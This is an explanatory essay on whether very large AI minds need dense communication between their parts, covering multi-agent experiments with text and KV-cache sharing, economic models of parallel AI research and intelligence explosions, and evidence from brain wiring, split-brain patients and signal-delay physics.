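|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

With 100 tokens, neither a single agent nor a team could reason usefully. With 1,000, the single agent was clearly ahead. With 10,000, debate and repeated attempts nearly caught up, but the chain of workers was about four points behind.

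The chain of workers is the most informative comparison for whether thinking needs dense communication. Both the chain and the single agent work through the question in order, but the single agent can draw on its entire cache at each step, while the workers in the chain depend on messages from earlier workers. The four-point gap is therefore a rough estimate of how much performance is lost by splitting one line of thought into pieces joined by short texts. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the chain also wrote about twice as many thinking tokens as the single agent, because the limit was only a maximum. The chain mentioned twice as many people, places and things in its reasoning, but often drifted from the question.

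Tran and Kiela explain the result with the *data processing inequality*, a theorem from information theory. If an agent writes a message using only the information in front of it, the message can't contain more about the answer than that information does. An agent that makes perfect use of everything it has read can therefore never do worse than one that reads only a summary of it.

Real models don't make perfect use of what they read. In another experiment, Tran and Kiela replaced part of the text with random tokens. The single agent did better when they replaced 30% of the text, but the chain of workers did better when they replaced 70%, apparently because dividing the work helped filter out the random tokens. Adding irrelevant sentences narrowed the single agent's lead but didn't remove it. The theorem also assumes that one agent has access to all the information, so it doesn't apply if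 there is too much material for one context window or if each agent has to gather its own.

A team of agents can do better than a single agent on very long tasks, even when the steps have to happen in order. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models a trade-off in which an agent makes more mistakes as its context fills up, but loses information whenever it hands over to another. It describes a system that completed a million-step task without error by treating each step as a separate small task, whereas no single agent came close to completing it. Splitting the work this way makes each step more reliable because the model has less to keep track of, though the number of sequential steps stays the same. If a few lines of text can describe the state of the task, the steps could run on different machines with little communication.

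### Sending caches instead of words

Since about 2024, researchers have tried to let models share internal states directly. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) lists several approaches. An early one, CIPHER, sends a weighted average of all the words the model might have written next instead of one chosen word. Others send *hidden states*, also called activations. The newest methods mostly send KV caches, and the survey *Beyond tokens* (2026) lists nine that do.

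In LatentMAS, all the agents are copies of the same model. The sender thinks without writing words, and the system places the sender's cache in front of the receiver's, as if the receiver had done that thinking itself. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), which introduced the system, reports that it is more accurate, uses fewer tokens and runs faster than both single models and teams that exchange text. It was 2.8% more accurate on average than teams using text, but did slightly worse on some tests.

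A gain of this kind doesn't prove that the receiver used the sender's thoughts. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) tested this in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* by secretly giving the receiver a cache from a different question. If the receiver does just as well with the wrong cache, the content of the right one can't explain the gain. In one set of tests, only the sender saw the facts needed for the answer, and the receiver had to choose among four options. In the others, the receiver could have solved the problem alone. The receiver in the table is always Qwen3-8B.

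| System and task | Cache from the right question | Cache from another question |
|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS, facts only the sender saw | 100% | 11% |
| KVComm, facts only the sender saw | 32% | 23% |
| Cache-to-Cache, facts only the sender saw | 23% | 23% |
| LatentMAS, school mathematics | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| LatentMAS, medical exam | 75.2% | 74.8% |

LatentMAS can clearly pass on facts. The 11% is lower than guessing would give because the wrong cache misled the receiver. But on ordinary mathematics and medical questions, the receiver scored almost the same whichever question the cache came from. A blank cache lowered the medical score by 14.7 points, so the receiver benefited from having a normal-looking cache, whatever it was about. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, did gain 1.5 points in mathematics from the right cache.

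KVComm sends only some of the layers, 11 out of 36 in this test, and passed on only a small part of the facts. Cheng and colleagues detected no transfer of facts with Cache-to-Cache, which uses a trained adapter to translate one model's cache into a form that a different model can use. They tested only one released version of each system, so other versions may work better, and they don't claim to show whether caches are better than text. To check that the task was possible, they put the facts into the receiver's prompt as a few short lines of text, and Qwen3-8B again answered every question correctly.

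### Saving time with caches

The evidence for greater speed is more promising. In *Latent Cache Flow*, Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026) describe an adapter that sends a compressed summary of what the receiver doesn't already know. In what they call early experiments, they report that it was 8.5 times as fast as communicating in text and produced 23% more answers that exactly matched the correct one. The adapter can also be much smaller than Cache-to-Cache's, at 13 megabytes instead of 956.

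Sharing caches can save time because the sender doesn't have to write its message one token at a time. At 100 tokens a second, a 500-token message takes five seconds to write. Sending the uncompressed cache for the same message over a 100-megabit home connection takes about six seconds, which saves no time. Sending caches therefore makes most sense between machines with fast links, unless engineers can make the caches much smaller.

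Researchers have made some progress in reducing how much of a cache agents need to send. *KVMARK* mentions a method that keeps only 10% to 20% of the positions in a cache, and *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* proposes sending a single layer. One layer of the 74-megabyte cache would be about 2 megabytes, which the home connection could send in a sixth of a second. KVComm's results are a reason for caution, because it lost most of the facts even though it sent nearly a third of the layers.

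Sharing caches is also harder when the models differ. *Agent Primitives* (2026) uses only agents that run the same model, so that the receiver can interpret what it gets. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) proposes a way to blend the caches of models of different sizes without training. However, both models first read the same prompt, so the receiver gets the other model's interpretation of the prompt but no new facts. A superintelligence made of identical copies would avoid the difficulty of sharing caches between different models, as long as the copies didn't diverge by learning different things.

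### Agents that read one another's words as they appear

Agents can also communicate more densely by exchanging text more often. In Hsu, Buffelli and colleagues' *Group Think* (2025), one model writes several chains of thought at once, and each chain can see every new token in the others, so it can stop mid-sentence if another is already doing the same work. Hogwild! Inference, a related method, also lets parallel chains share a cache.

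Hsu and colleagues tested the idea on making lists, problems that divide into parts, and programming, using existing models without special training. At first, a group of n chains worked about n times faster than a single chain, but the advantage shrank once the task was nearly complete. In programming, a single chain remained far from a solution, while groups of more than four often found one. These comparisons allow each chain the same number of tokens, so a group of four writes four times as many in total. They are therefore fair comparisons of waiting time but not of computing power. On a personal computer, the extra chains add little time because they can share each reading of the parameters from memory.

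All of the chains ran on one model, but they might not have to. If each chain produced 100 tokens a second and messages between distant computers took 50 milliseconds, the others' words would reach each chain about five tokens late. Sending the tokens would take almost no bandwidth, though every computer would have to process all the other chains' tokens itself. If the computers sent their caches instead, each chain of Qwen3-8B would produce about 118 megabits a second, slightly more than the home connection can carry. A useful experiment would delay the tokens on purpose and measure how much worse the group does. If a five-token delay made little difference, even word-by-word collaboration could work between cities.

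### Whether text is sufficient or just familiar

One explanation for these results is that text already contains most of what agents need from one another. Much of a model's cache may only help that model choose its next words, and be useless to other agents. The tests by Cheng and colleagues fit this explanation, since the richer channel added almost nothing when the receiver could solve the problem itself, and a few lines of text were enough when it couldn't.

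Another explanation is that today's models can't make good use of anything but text. They learned from text that people wrote for other people, and most systems that share caches add this ability after the models are trained, with little or no further training. The tests also consist mostly of short problems that one agent can handle, so even an excellent channel would have had little chance to improve the results.

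The results so far can't separate the two explanations. Researchers could test them by training a team of agents from the start with a channel for internal states, on problems that no member can solve alone. They could then narrow the channel while keeping the total computation the same. A sharp drop in performance would be strong evidence that dense communication is needed, especially if extra text couldn't make up for the narrower channel.

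One copy of a model can rebuild another copy's cache from that copy's complete text, which gives the loosely connected view some support regardless of how researchers trained the model. But rebuilding takes computing power, and a copy can't read everything that a million others write. If a busy copy could learn more from internal states than from a written summary that took the same computing power to process, a large collective might benefit greatly from sharing them, and fast links would become much more valuable.

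## Dividing research among many AI researchers

Economists have spent decades trying to measure how much faster knowledge grows when more people work on it at the same time. Research is the most closely studied example of dividing advanced thinking among many people. The results matter for AI because a company could run millions of copies of a model that does research, but would gain little if the copies kept making the same discoveries.

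### Stepping on toes and fishing out

Most of this work builds on an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes it in a form equivalent to:

rate of progress = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*)

*A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers working at once, and *δ* is how productive each one is. The exponent *β* represents "fishing out", which means that ideas get harder to find once the easy ones have been found. The exponent *λ* represents "stepping on toes". If *λ* is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If *λ* is lower, progress less than doubles because researchers partly duplicate one another's work or get in one another's way. This shortfall is the *parallelisation penalty*.

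With *λ* = 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make progress 100^0.5, or ten, times as fast.

| *λ* | Speed with 100 times the researchers | Speed with a million times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 times | 1,000,000 times |
| 0.75 | 32 times | 32,000 times |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 0.25 | 3.2 times | 32 times |

A large population of researchers would still be very useful even with a large penalty. At *λ* = 0.5, a million times as many researchers would do a decade's work in under four days. At *λ* = 0.25, they would need almost four months.

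### Estimates of λ

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses an exponent *λ* of 0.75 for research input. Older studies collected in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) give exponents from 0.10 to 0.85, many well below 0.5. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) cites a 2020 analysis by Sequeira and Neves that pooled many such estimates and found fairly strong diminishing returns. The range is too wide to be much use for very large populations of researchers, because a million times as many researchers would speed up progress only fourfold at 0.10 but more than 100,000-fold at 0.85.

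Part of the trouble is measurement. Economists count research input in dollars or researchers, and output in patents or economic productivity, and none of these tracks ideas very closely. But better data wouldn't solve the main problem, which is that stepping on toes and fishing out look alike in the historical record. When technology grows at a steady rate, the equation implies:

*λ* × growth rate of researchers = *β* × growth rate of technology

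Suppose the number of researchers grows by 4% a year and technology by 1%. A *λ* of 1 with a *β* of 4 fits these figures, but so does a *λ* of 0.25 with a *β* of 1, so a record of steady growth can't distinguish them. Yet if the number of researchers suddenly rose a hundredfold, progress would at first be 100 times as fast under the first pair of values and about three times as fast under the second. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) adds that technology has no natural unit, so *λ* can be estimated from the data only in combination with other parameters.

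*λ* may also fall as the population grows. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a fast-growing population of AI researchers could divide up the most divisible tasks first, leaving later additions with tasks that divide less well. An estimate of *λ* from human research would then be too high for a much larger AI workforce.

### Models of an intelligence explosion

In an *intelligence explosion*, AI systems improve AI, and the improved systems do so faster, so progress keeps accelerating. The simplest models assume that AI can already do all the research. The number of researchers is then computing power multiplied by software efficiency, so *A* in Jones's equation also determines *L*. With computing power fixed, the rate of progress becomes proportional to *A*^(1 + *λ* − *β*). If *λ* is larger than *β*, doubling efficiency more than doubles the rate of progress, and efficiency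 in the model becomes infinite at a definite date. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) states the condition as *r* = *λ*/*β* > 1.

This ratio is the only quantity that modellers can estimate from steady growth, and they can do so without knowing *λ* itself. Among the estimates Tadepalli collects, Eth and Davidson (2025) put *r* between 1 and 4, while other groups found 0.83 for computer chess and 1.89 for language models. His own central estimate is 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52.

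Tadepalli objects to a different assumption in these models, that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Under this assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. This is close to the dispute over whether a million human-level copies could match a single better mind. Tadepalli's own model separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it does per chip, and progress keeps accelerating only if both improve fast enough. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of his simulations, though he warns against reading the figure as a probability.

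Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that acceleration sustains itself if each one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities raises research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised productivity by 9% since coding agents appeared, and they think this figure has been rising. In their model, the productivity gain per point can change, and a limit on how many researchers can work together would make it shrink as AI improves.

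### A ceiling on useful research effort

Under Jones's equation, adding enough researchers can speed up progress without limit, provided *λ* is above zero. At *λ* = 0.5, about 13 million times as many researchers would finish a decade's work in a day. Eth and Davidson's model also sets no limit on the speed of progress. Trammell (2026), head of economics at Epoch AI, considers this lack of a limit implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, an article summarising his paper *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*.

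His example is a factory in which robots build robots. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to identify possible improvements, implement them and test them, probably over several rounds. A sufficiently accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, but until someone builds one, adding engineers can't eliminate the wait for test results.

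The simulator is an example of what Trammell calls *parallelization technology*, meaning whatever lets people or machines divide research, coordinate it and combine the results. Anthropic's software for teams of agents is another. In his model:

effective research input = the smaller of raw research input and parallelization technology

If today's tools allow only 10,000 researchers to work usefully on a problem, increasing the number to a million adds nothing. Better tools can raise that limit, so the value of adding researchers depends heavily on how fast it rises.

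| How fast parallelization technology improves | What happens once AI automates research |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as effective research input grows | The models without a ceiling remain correct |
| Faster than the technological frontier, but more slowly than research input | An explosion still happens, but more slowly |
| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Growth may become faster, but doesn't keep accelerating |

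Historical estimates of *r* can still rule out an explosion in Trammell's model. If software has improved more slowly than research input has grown, automated research won't cause one. If software has improved faster, the outcome also depends on the ceiling. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held back progress more than a shortage of ways to divide the work, so the ceiling has rarely mattered and past data are a poor guide to where it is.

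He doesn't estimate how fast the ceiling rises, and he says it may not delay an explosion at all. He identifies a missing parameter, but his argument isn't evidence that the parameter is low.

### Waiting for experiments

Some research steps have to happen in order, which is one reason to expect a limit on how much adding AI researchers can speed up research. A training run consists of such steps, and researchers often need its result before they can design the next run. More chips allow more runs at once, but don't necessarily make any single run finish sooner. Researchers also can't avoid the sequence by trying every possible model at once. Trammell points out that even if each parameter were a single bit, a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2^(10 trillion) possible versions, far too many to store.

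In a 104-hour campaign described in *Athanor* (2026), agents ran experiments on training methods for language models. They spent 87% of their session time waiting for jobs to finish and 3.6% reasoning. By Amdahl's law, agents that reasoned instantly would have finished less than 4% sooner. A typical agent turn took four seconds, while a reinforcement-learning run took 1.6 hours and a full evaluation 26 minutes. The campaign therefore had time for only about 50 consecutive rounds of one run and one evaluation, however many agents took part.

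The number of chips can also limit experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent 90% of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) therefore treats computing power for research as a separate input from labour. If the number of researchers grows but the number of chips doesn't, researchers will have to wait to run experiments. The delay would look like a parallelisation penalty, but adding chips would reduce it.

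Ord arrives at a similar limit by looking at *generation time*, the time an AI system takes to produce an improved successor. If this loop always takes at least a month, it can run at most 12 times a year. Growth can still be faster than exponential if each loop brings a bigger percentage gain than the last, but it can't reach infinity on a definite date. If each loop brings the same percentage gain, growth settles into a fast exponential, much like the outcome Trammell expects when parallelization technology improves slowly. Ord thinks some loops could take seconds, such as redesigning the software around a fixed model, but expects them to run out of improvements quickly unless the model also gets better.

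### Coordinating a million researchers

Trammell's other reason for a ceiling is that researchers have to coordinate. A million AI researchers need to make plans that don't overlap, learn from one another's results, choose among promising directions and combine what they find.

New copies of an AI researcher can start with the same knowledge, without the years of education people need, and all of them can share code, experiment records and other machine-readable results. Trammell expects a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together when machines replace people. But if the number of AI researchers keeps growing, it could eventually reach that higher limit too.

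Copies that know the same things are also more likely to duplicate each other's work, because they tend to have the same ideas. Trammell calls the current lack of variety among AIs a severe limitation, and says a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects that further training could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones.

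AI researchers could have other advantages that don't depend on how many there are. Each copy could develop better judgement about which experiments to run, and presumably none would leave to start a rival company. Better judgement helps most when experiments are slow, since a researcher who needs five attempts to find a good method finishes in a quarter of the time taken by one who needs twenty. A limit on the number of useful researchers would therefore be weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion if each researcher also improved quickly.

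One reply in online discussion is that agents able to exchange internal states and learn continually would probably solve the coordination problem. The main limit would then be the need to run some experiments one after another. That is possible, but current systems for sharing internal states have shown little benefit on problems that one agent could already solve. Another reply is that the ceiling applies only to technological progress. An economy where robots build more robots could still grow explosively with unchanged technology.

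### Growing populations of agents on one problem

Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. This could show how many agents can work on a problem before extra ones mostly duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools raise that number.

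Such an experiment can separate the two effects that are combined in historical data, because every population starts from the same place and has the same ideas left to find. Comparing how long each population takes to reach a given result is more informative than comparing final scores, since a 20% higher score may take a little more work or a hundred times more. If 100 agents need one hour for what a single agent does in ten hours, *λ* is 0.5 over that range.

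In the longer paper he also suggests studying past improvements to NanoGPT. If the improvements work independently, different researchers could have found them at the same time. If each helps only once another is in place, researchers probably had to find them in order.

Several studies from 2026 come close to carrying out parts of this programme. The largest, *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), put teams of 16 to 100 agents with a shared forum on each of four problems, including sorting the points of a network into categories and writing fast code for part of a language model. Its title states its general conclusion. But the teams of 64 and 100 had only one or two runs per problem, so chance could have considerably affected their results. Such tests are expensive. One team of 100 agents on the coding problem needed 140 advanced AI chips for 12 hours.

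*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) reports less encouraging results. Four agents working separately beat one agent on three of four tasks, in one case by 21%, but brought no gain on nanochat, a small language model whose training is close to the problem that Trammell suggests. On two of the tasks, they improved by less than 3% in the second half of the budget. Letting agents communicate improved their results by 13% on one task and made them slightly worse on another, and their progress still levelled off. Progress resumed when the agents discarded their working histories and started afresh, which suggests that their earlier thinking had been limiting them, rather than a lack of communication.

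*AutoScientists* (2026) had more success with nanochat by letting agents organise themselves into three teams, which worked at the same time on the model's structure, its training schedule and the rule for updating its parameters. The seven reported improvements came from different lines of research, which suggests that some of this work divides well. However, one of the seven only recalibrated the starting point. The agents also consulted the same test score throughout, so part of the gain may not carry over to new data.

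*AIRA_2* (2026) ran one, two, four and eight agents for 72 hours and fitted a formula to their results. By this formula, performance approaches perfection as the number of agents grows, however little time they have. The formula may predict the results of small teams well, but it leaves no possibility that performance levels off below perfection as teams grow. In *ResearchGym* (2026), letting a single agent run several experiments at once did not improve its results and sometimes made them worse, because the agent spent its time fixing failed jobs. More capable agents would probably avoid many of these failures.

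None of these experiments establishes *λ* for large populations. A team of 100 is tiny compared with the millions of copies in the argument about superintelligence, and a problem with a clear score is easier to divide than a search for a new scientific theory.

### Limits that faster links would not remove

A low ceiling doesn't imply a need for dense communication. If agents wait two hours for an experiment, a message that takes 50 milliseconds to cross a continent adds less than a thousandth of a percent to the wait. Two agents on the same server can also duplicate each other's work as easily as agents on different continents if neither reads the other's plans.

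As in smaller teams, reading those plans is harder than sending them. If a million AI researchers each posted a 100-token plan every hour, the posts would use less than 1% of a 100-megabit home connection, but an agent that read them all would have to process nearly 28,000 tokens a second. The forum for the teams of 64 and 100 agents already had to limit its index to unread posts and the newest 100 titles. Large populations would need good summaries, search tools and some specialization, all of which count as parallelization technology and work over slow links.

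Fast links within an experiment would help because tightly connected chips can finish a training run sooner, up to the limit set by the critical batch size. A research organisation might therefore want many separate clusters, each with dense communication inside it. Fast links between AI researchers would also help if sharing internal states turned out to work much better than exchanging text.

For research that depends on experiments like today's, the evidence favours loose connections between researchers, though it also suggests that adding researchers eventually stops helping. Better tools could change this. If a superintelligence could replace a two-hour experiment with a simulation that took a tenth of a second, a 50-millisecond delay would matter a great deal whenever the next simulation depended on a result from elsewhere. Delaying the agents' posts in the scaling experiment by different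 amounts, from a second to an hour, could test how much delay matters.

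## Wiring and signal delay in brains and very large minds

A research team divides a problem among several brains, and each brain is itself a network of parts that have to communicate. The brain is the only general intelligence that engineers didn't design. Researchers can measure how much of it is wiring, how much energy its signals use, and what happens when a surgeon cuts the corpus callosum, the large bundle of fibers that connects its two halves. In minds much larger or faster than a brain, the speed of light also limits communication between the parts.

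### How wiring grows with the brain

The cerebral cortex is the brain's folded outer layer. Its *grey matter* contains the cell bodies of neurons and their short connections. The *white matter* beneath it consists mostly of axons, long fibres that carry signals between distant areas. The volume of white matter is about 12% that of grey matter in a mouse and about 50% in a sea lion.

Zhang and Sejnowski (2000), in *A universal scaling law between gray matter and white matter*, compared 59 species of mammals and found that white matter volume grows as grey matter volume to the power 1.23. Doubling the grey matter therefore multiplies the white matter by about 2.3. From mouse to sea lion, the grey matter grows about 1,000-fold and the white matter about 4,300-fold.

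Their explanation is mostly geometric. They assume each piece of cortex sends out the same number of long fibres in every species. The fibres get longer as the brain gets wider, and width grows with the cube root of volume, so multiplying number by length gives an exponent of 1 + 1/3, or 4/3. Larger brains have a slightly thicker cortex and so less surface for their volume, which brings the exponent down close to the measured value.

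Later work disputes that one law covers all mammals. *White Matter Volume and White/Gray Matter Ratio in Mammalian Species* (2019) finds no universal relationship and attributes the differences to how the cortex folds. *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification* finds separate patterns for rodents and primates. Werbos and Wack (2026) say in *Beyond scaling* that doubling the number of neurons roughly quadruples the white matter in rodents but only about doubles it in primates. They attribute the slower growth in primates partly to a smaller share of neurons keeping long-range connections as the brain grows.

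The primate pattern gives some support to the loosely connected view, since the lineage that produced humans evolved larger brains without wiring every part to every other part. However, *Relation of connectome topology to brain volume across 103 mammalian species* reports that the brain's modules, its groups of closely connected areas, become more compact and more densely connected as brains get larger.

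### The energy cost of signals

In *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, Levy and Calvert (2021) estimate that the cortex uses about 0.1 watts for computation and 3.5 watts for long-distance communication. The ratio depends on what counts as computation inside a neuron. An earlier version of the estimate gave a ratio of a little over 20.

These figures show that communication was useful enough for evolution to favor using a large share of the brain's energy on it. They don't show that the brain moves a lot of data, because neurons may use a lot of energy per bit. Computer chips also use a lot of energy to move data. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* (2026) cites an estimate that fetching two numbers from memory can take about 64,000 times as much energy as adding them. That is a good reason to keep data close to where a processor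 uses it, but it applies just as much inside each of a million separate computers as inside one large machine.

### How few axons connect distant areas

Rosen and Halgren (2022), in *An estimation of the absolute number of axons*, used brain scans to estimate the number of long-range connections in the human cortex. Scans can trace the paths of fibres but give only the relative strength of each connection, so they calibrated the scans on the *corpus callosum*, the thick band of fibres that joins the two hemispheres. Microscope studies had found about 370,000 axons per square millimetre there, and its average cross-section was 689 square millimetres, so it contains about 260 million axons. They divided this number by the strength of the same connection in the scans to get two axons per unit of strength, then applied that rate to the rest of the cortex.

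If the cortex is divided into 360 areas, a typical pair in the same hemisphere shares about 6,200 axons, and a typical pair in opposite hemispheres about 1,300. Fewer than 22% of the cortex's main long-range neurons send an axon outside their own area, and fewer than 11% send one beyond a neighbouring area. Even Broca's and Wernicke's areas, two regions important for language, are connected by less than 5% of the axons in the large tracts that run between them.

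The estimate is rough, and the typical counts fell to about 1,100 and 130 when Rosen and Halgren repeated it with another group's method of tracing fibres. But the total can't be much higher than their main estimate, because that many axons of normal thickness would already fill about 96% of the white matter. *The highways and byways of the brain* (Hilgetag and Zikopoulos, 2022) calls the number of fibres between most areas astoundingly small.

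### Cutting the link between the hemispheres

Since the 1940s, surgeons have occasionally cut the corpus callosum to stop severe epileptic seizures from spreading. The operation leaves some smaller connections deeper in the brain intact. Most *split-brain* patients walk, talk and manage daily life much as they did before.

In the 1960s, Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and their colleagues revealed the deficits by showing each hemisphere something different. Whatever appears to the left of the point where a person is looking goes first to the right hemisphere, and in most people only the left hemisphere can speak. When the word "key" flashed on the left, a patient would typically report seeing nothing, yet could pick out a key by touch with the left hand, which the right hemisphere controls. Patients also had great difficulty saying whether two pictures on opposite sides were the same.

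Researchers still argue over whether the operation creates two minds. Pinto and colleagues (2017) tested two patients who could report the presence and location of an object anywhere in their field of view, whether they answered aloud or with either hand, but couldn't compare objects across the midline. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation divides perception but leaves consciousness whole. Volz and colleagues (2018) replied that each hemisphere has some control over both sides of the body. They added that the hemispheres may also cue each other through the body, for instance when one detects an eye movement made by the other.

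Communication complexity may explain why the patients failed at some tasks and not others. Reporting that something has appeared takes one bit, and reporting roughly where takes a few more, so a weak connection or a glance could carry the message. Comparing two detailed pictures takes many more bits. Brain scans by Santander and colleagues (2025) suggest that the callosum also has spare capacity. Activity in the two hemispheres remained well coordinated when surgeons had left about a centimetre of the callosum at the back.

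Split-brain patients are evidence that a mind can lose most of its largest internal link and keep most of its abilities. However, their hemispheres had worked together for years before the operation, so each already knew most of what the other knew. A superintelligence trained with dense communication and then divided might have the same advantage, but one that had to learn in separate pieces would not. The patients' ability to manage daily life is also a weak test of the kind of thinking that would make a system superintelligent.

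### Speech, axons and organisations

Much less information passes between people's brains each second than within them. Coupé and colleagues (2019) compared 17 languages and found that speech carries about 39 bits a second on average, and that languages with more information in each syllable tend to be spoken more slowly. The table compares this rate with those of the brain's own links, assuming that each axon carries ten bits a second, which is only a guess.

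| Channel | Axons | Rough data rate |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | – | 39 bits a second |
| Typical pair of areas in opposite hemispheres | 1,300 | 13 kilobits a second |
| Typical pair of areas in one hemisphere | 6,200 | 62 kilobits a second |
| Everything one area sends to all the others | 6.8 million | 68 megabits a second |
| Corpus callosum | 260 million | 2.6 gigabits a second |

By this estimate, the corpus callosum carries more than 60 million times as much data as speech, but far less than an ordinary link in an AI data centre. A good home connection could carry everything that one of the 360 areas sends to the rest. Werbos and Wack say that signals take between a few milliseconds and more than 15 milliseconds to cross the callosum. Light in optical fibre travels 3,000 km in 15 milliseconds, so an engineer could put the two halves of a simulated brain in cities hundreds of kilometres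 apart without much more delay than the axons already have.

This works only at human speed. If the simulation ran 1,000 times faster, the halves would have to exchange 2.6 terabits a second, and the 15 milliseconds would shrink to 15 microseconds, long enough for light to travel 3 km through fibre.

The data rates also understate what speech conveys, since a bit of speech can convey much more than a bit of nerve activity. Wolfram, in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, describes language as a way to package some features of a brain's activity so that another brain can form a comparable thought. He suggests that larger brains might need more words, or a richer kind of language, because they would have more concepts to express. A larger vocabulary need not take much more bandwidth. Picking one of roughly 30,000 common words takes about 15 bits, and picking one of ten million concepts takes about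 23. But both minds have to know the concept already, and teaching a new one could take far more bits.

Some people argue that organisations are already an example of a greater intelligence whose parts communicate slowly. A company can design an airliner that none of its employees could design alone, though they communicate mostly through speech and writing. AI systems could communicate over the internet far faster than people can talk, so an organisation of AIs should be able to combine its members' work more easily.

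This is good evidence that much valuable work can be divided among capable minds, but it doesn't show that a single mind can be divided. In a company, speech at 39 bits a second connects whole, densely wired brains rather than separate brain areas. One objection raised online is that organisations wouldn't become 400,000 times as effective if their members could communicate 400,000 times as fast. That is surely right, but it supports the loosely connected view as much as it weakens it, because faster links would add little if speech isn't what holds most organisations back.

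### Sandberg's ratio of delay to thinking time

Distance matters only in relation to how fast a mind's parts work. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, expresses this with a ratio that he calls *S*. A signal takes a time of length divided by speed to cross a system. Dividing that delay by the duration of one cycle of the system's work gives the number of cycles that pass while the signal travels:

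*S* = length / (signal speed × cycle time)

A brain is about 0.1 metres long, its signals travel at about 100 metres a second, and a neuron's cycle takes about a millisecond, so *S* is about 1. In a later essay, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg gives a range of 0.1 to 10 for the brain, because signal delays and neuron firing rates vary a lot.

The answer depends heavily on what counts as a cycle. In the table, signals in the data centres travel at 200,000 km a second, the speed of light in fibre.

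| System | Cycle | *S* |
|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 1 millisecond, one neuron | 1 |
| Data centre 1 km across | 1 nanosecond, one tick of a chip's clock | 5,000 |
| Data centre 1 km across | 10 milliseconds, one reasoning step | 0.0005 |
| Two sites 1,000 km apart | 10 milliseconds, one reasoning step | 0.5 |
| Two sites on opposite sides of the Earth | 10 milliseconds, one reasoning step | 10 |

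The data centre is very spread out relative to a clock tick, since a signal takes 5,000 ticks to cross it, but relative to a whole reasoning step it is much more compact than a brain. The relevant row depends on how often the parts need one another's results. If distant parts exchange conclusions once per step, two sites 1,000 km apart are, by this measure, about as close together as the parts of a brain. If each step needs 100 exchanges in a row, the effective cycle is a tenth of a millisecond, and *S* reaches 1 at only 20 km. The ratio covers only latency, so a system with a low *S* can still have too little bandwidth.

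Sandberg also calculated how large a mind could be if it had to act as a whole at human speed. People take a few hundred milliseconds to perceive something and respond. Light travels 30,000 km in a tenth of a second, so he set the limit at that distance. In fibre, a signal covers 20,000 km in the same time, which is halfway round the Earth. These limits assume that a signal crosses the system only once per moment of thought. If each moment took five round trips, the limit in fibre would be 2,000 km. The limit also shrinks in proportion as thinking speeds up, so a mind connected by fibre that thought a million times as fast as a person could be only 20 metres across, even with a single crossing.

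### A planet made almost entirely of cables

Sandberg also sketched a planet-sized computer called Zeus to see what such limits would mean in practice. Zeus is a sphere of diamond-like material with a radius of 9,000 km and 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. Its processing units, or *nodes*, are 0.3 millimetres across and switch in about a picosecond (a trillionth of a second), so each node has an *S* of 1.

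Each node has about 100 links, of which 1% are long-range. Because each link joins two nodes, there is on average half a long link per node. A long link is about 12,000 km long on average and has a cross-section of 10⁻¹⁴ square metres, about a tenth of a micrometre on each side. Half a long link has a volume of about 6 × 10⁻⁸ cubic metres, while a node has a volume of 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ cubic metres. The long links therefore take up about 2,200 times as much space as the nodes, or more than 99.9% of the planet. Sandberg puts all the nodes in a surface layer 1,350 metres thick, much like a cortex, and fills the interior with cables.

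The links in Zeus scale the way white matter does. If the planet were ten times as wide, it would have room for 1,000 times as many nodes, but their long links would need 10,000 times as much space. The volume of links therefore grows as the volume of nodes to the power 4/3, the same exponent that Zhang and Sejnowski derived before correcting for the thickness of the cortex.

Sandberg assumed the number of long links at the start, so the design doesn't show that a planet-sized mind would need all these cables. If only one link in 10,000 were long-range, cables would still take up about 96% of the volume. With one in about 220,000, cables and nodes would take up equal space. The design does show that even sparse long-range connections take up an enormous amount of space at this size. They also don't make the planet respond quickly, since a signal between distant nodes takes about 40 billion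 node cycles to arrive.

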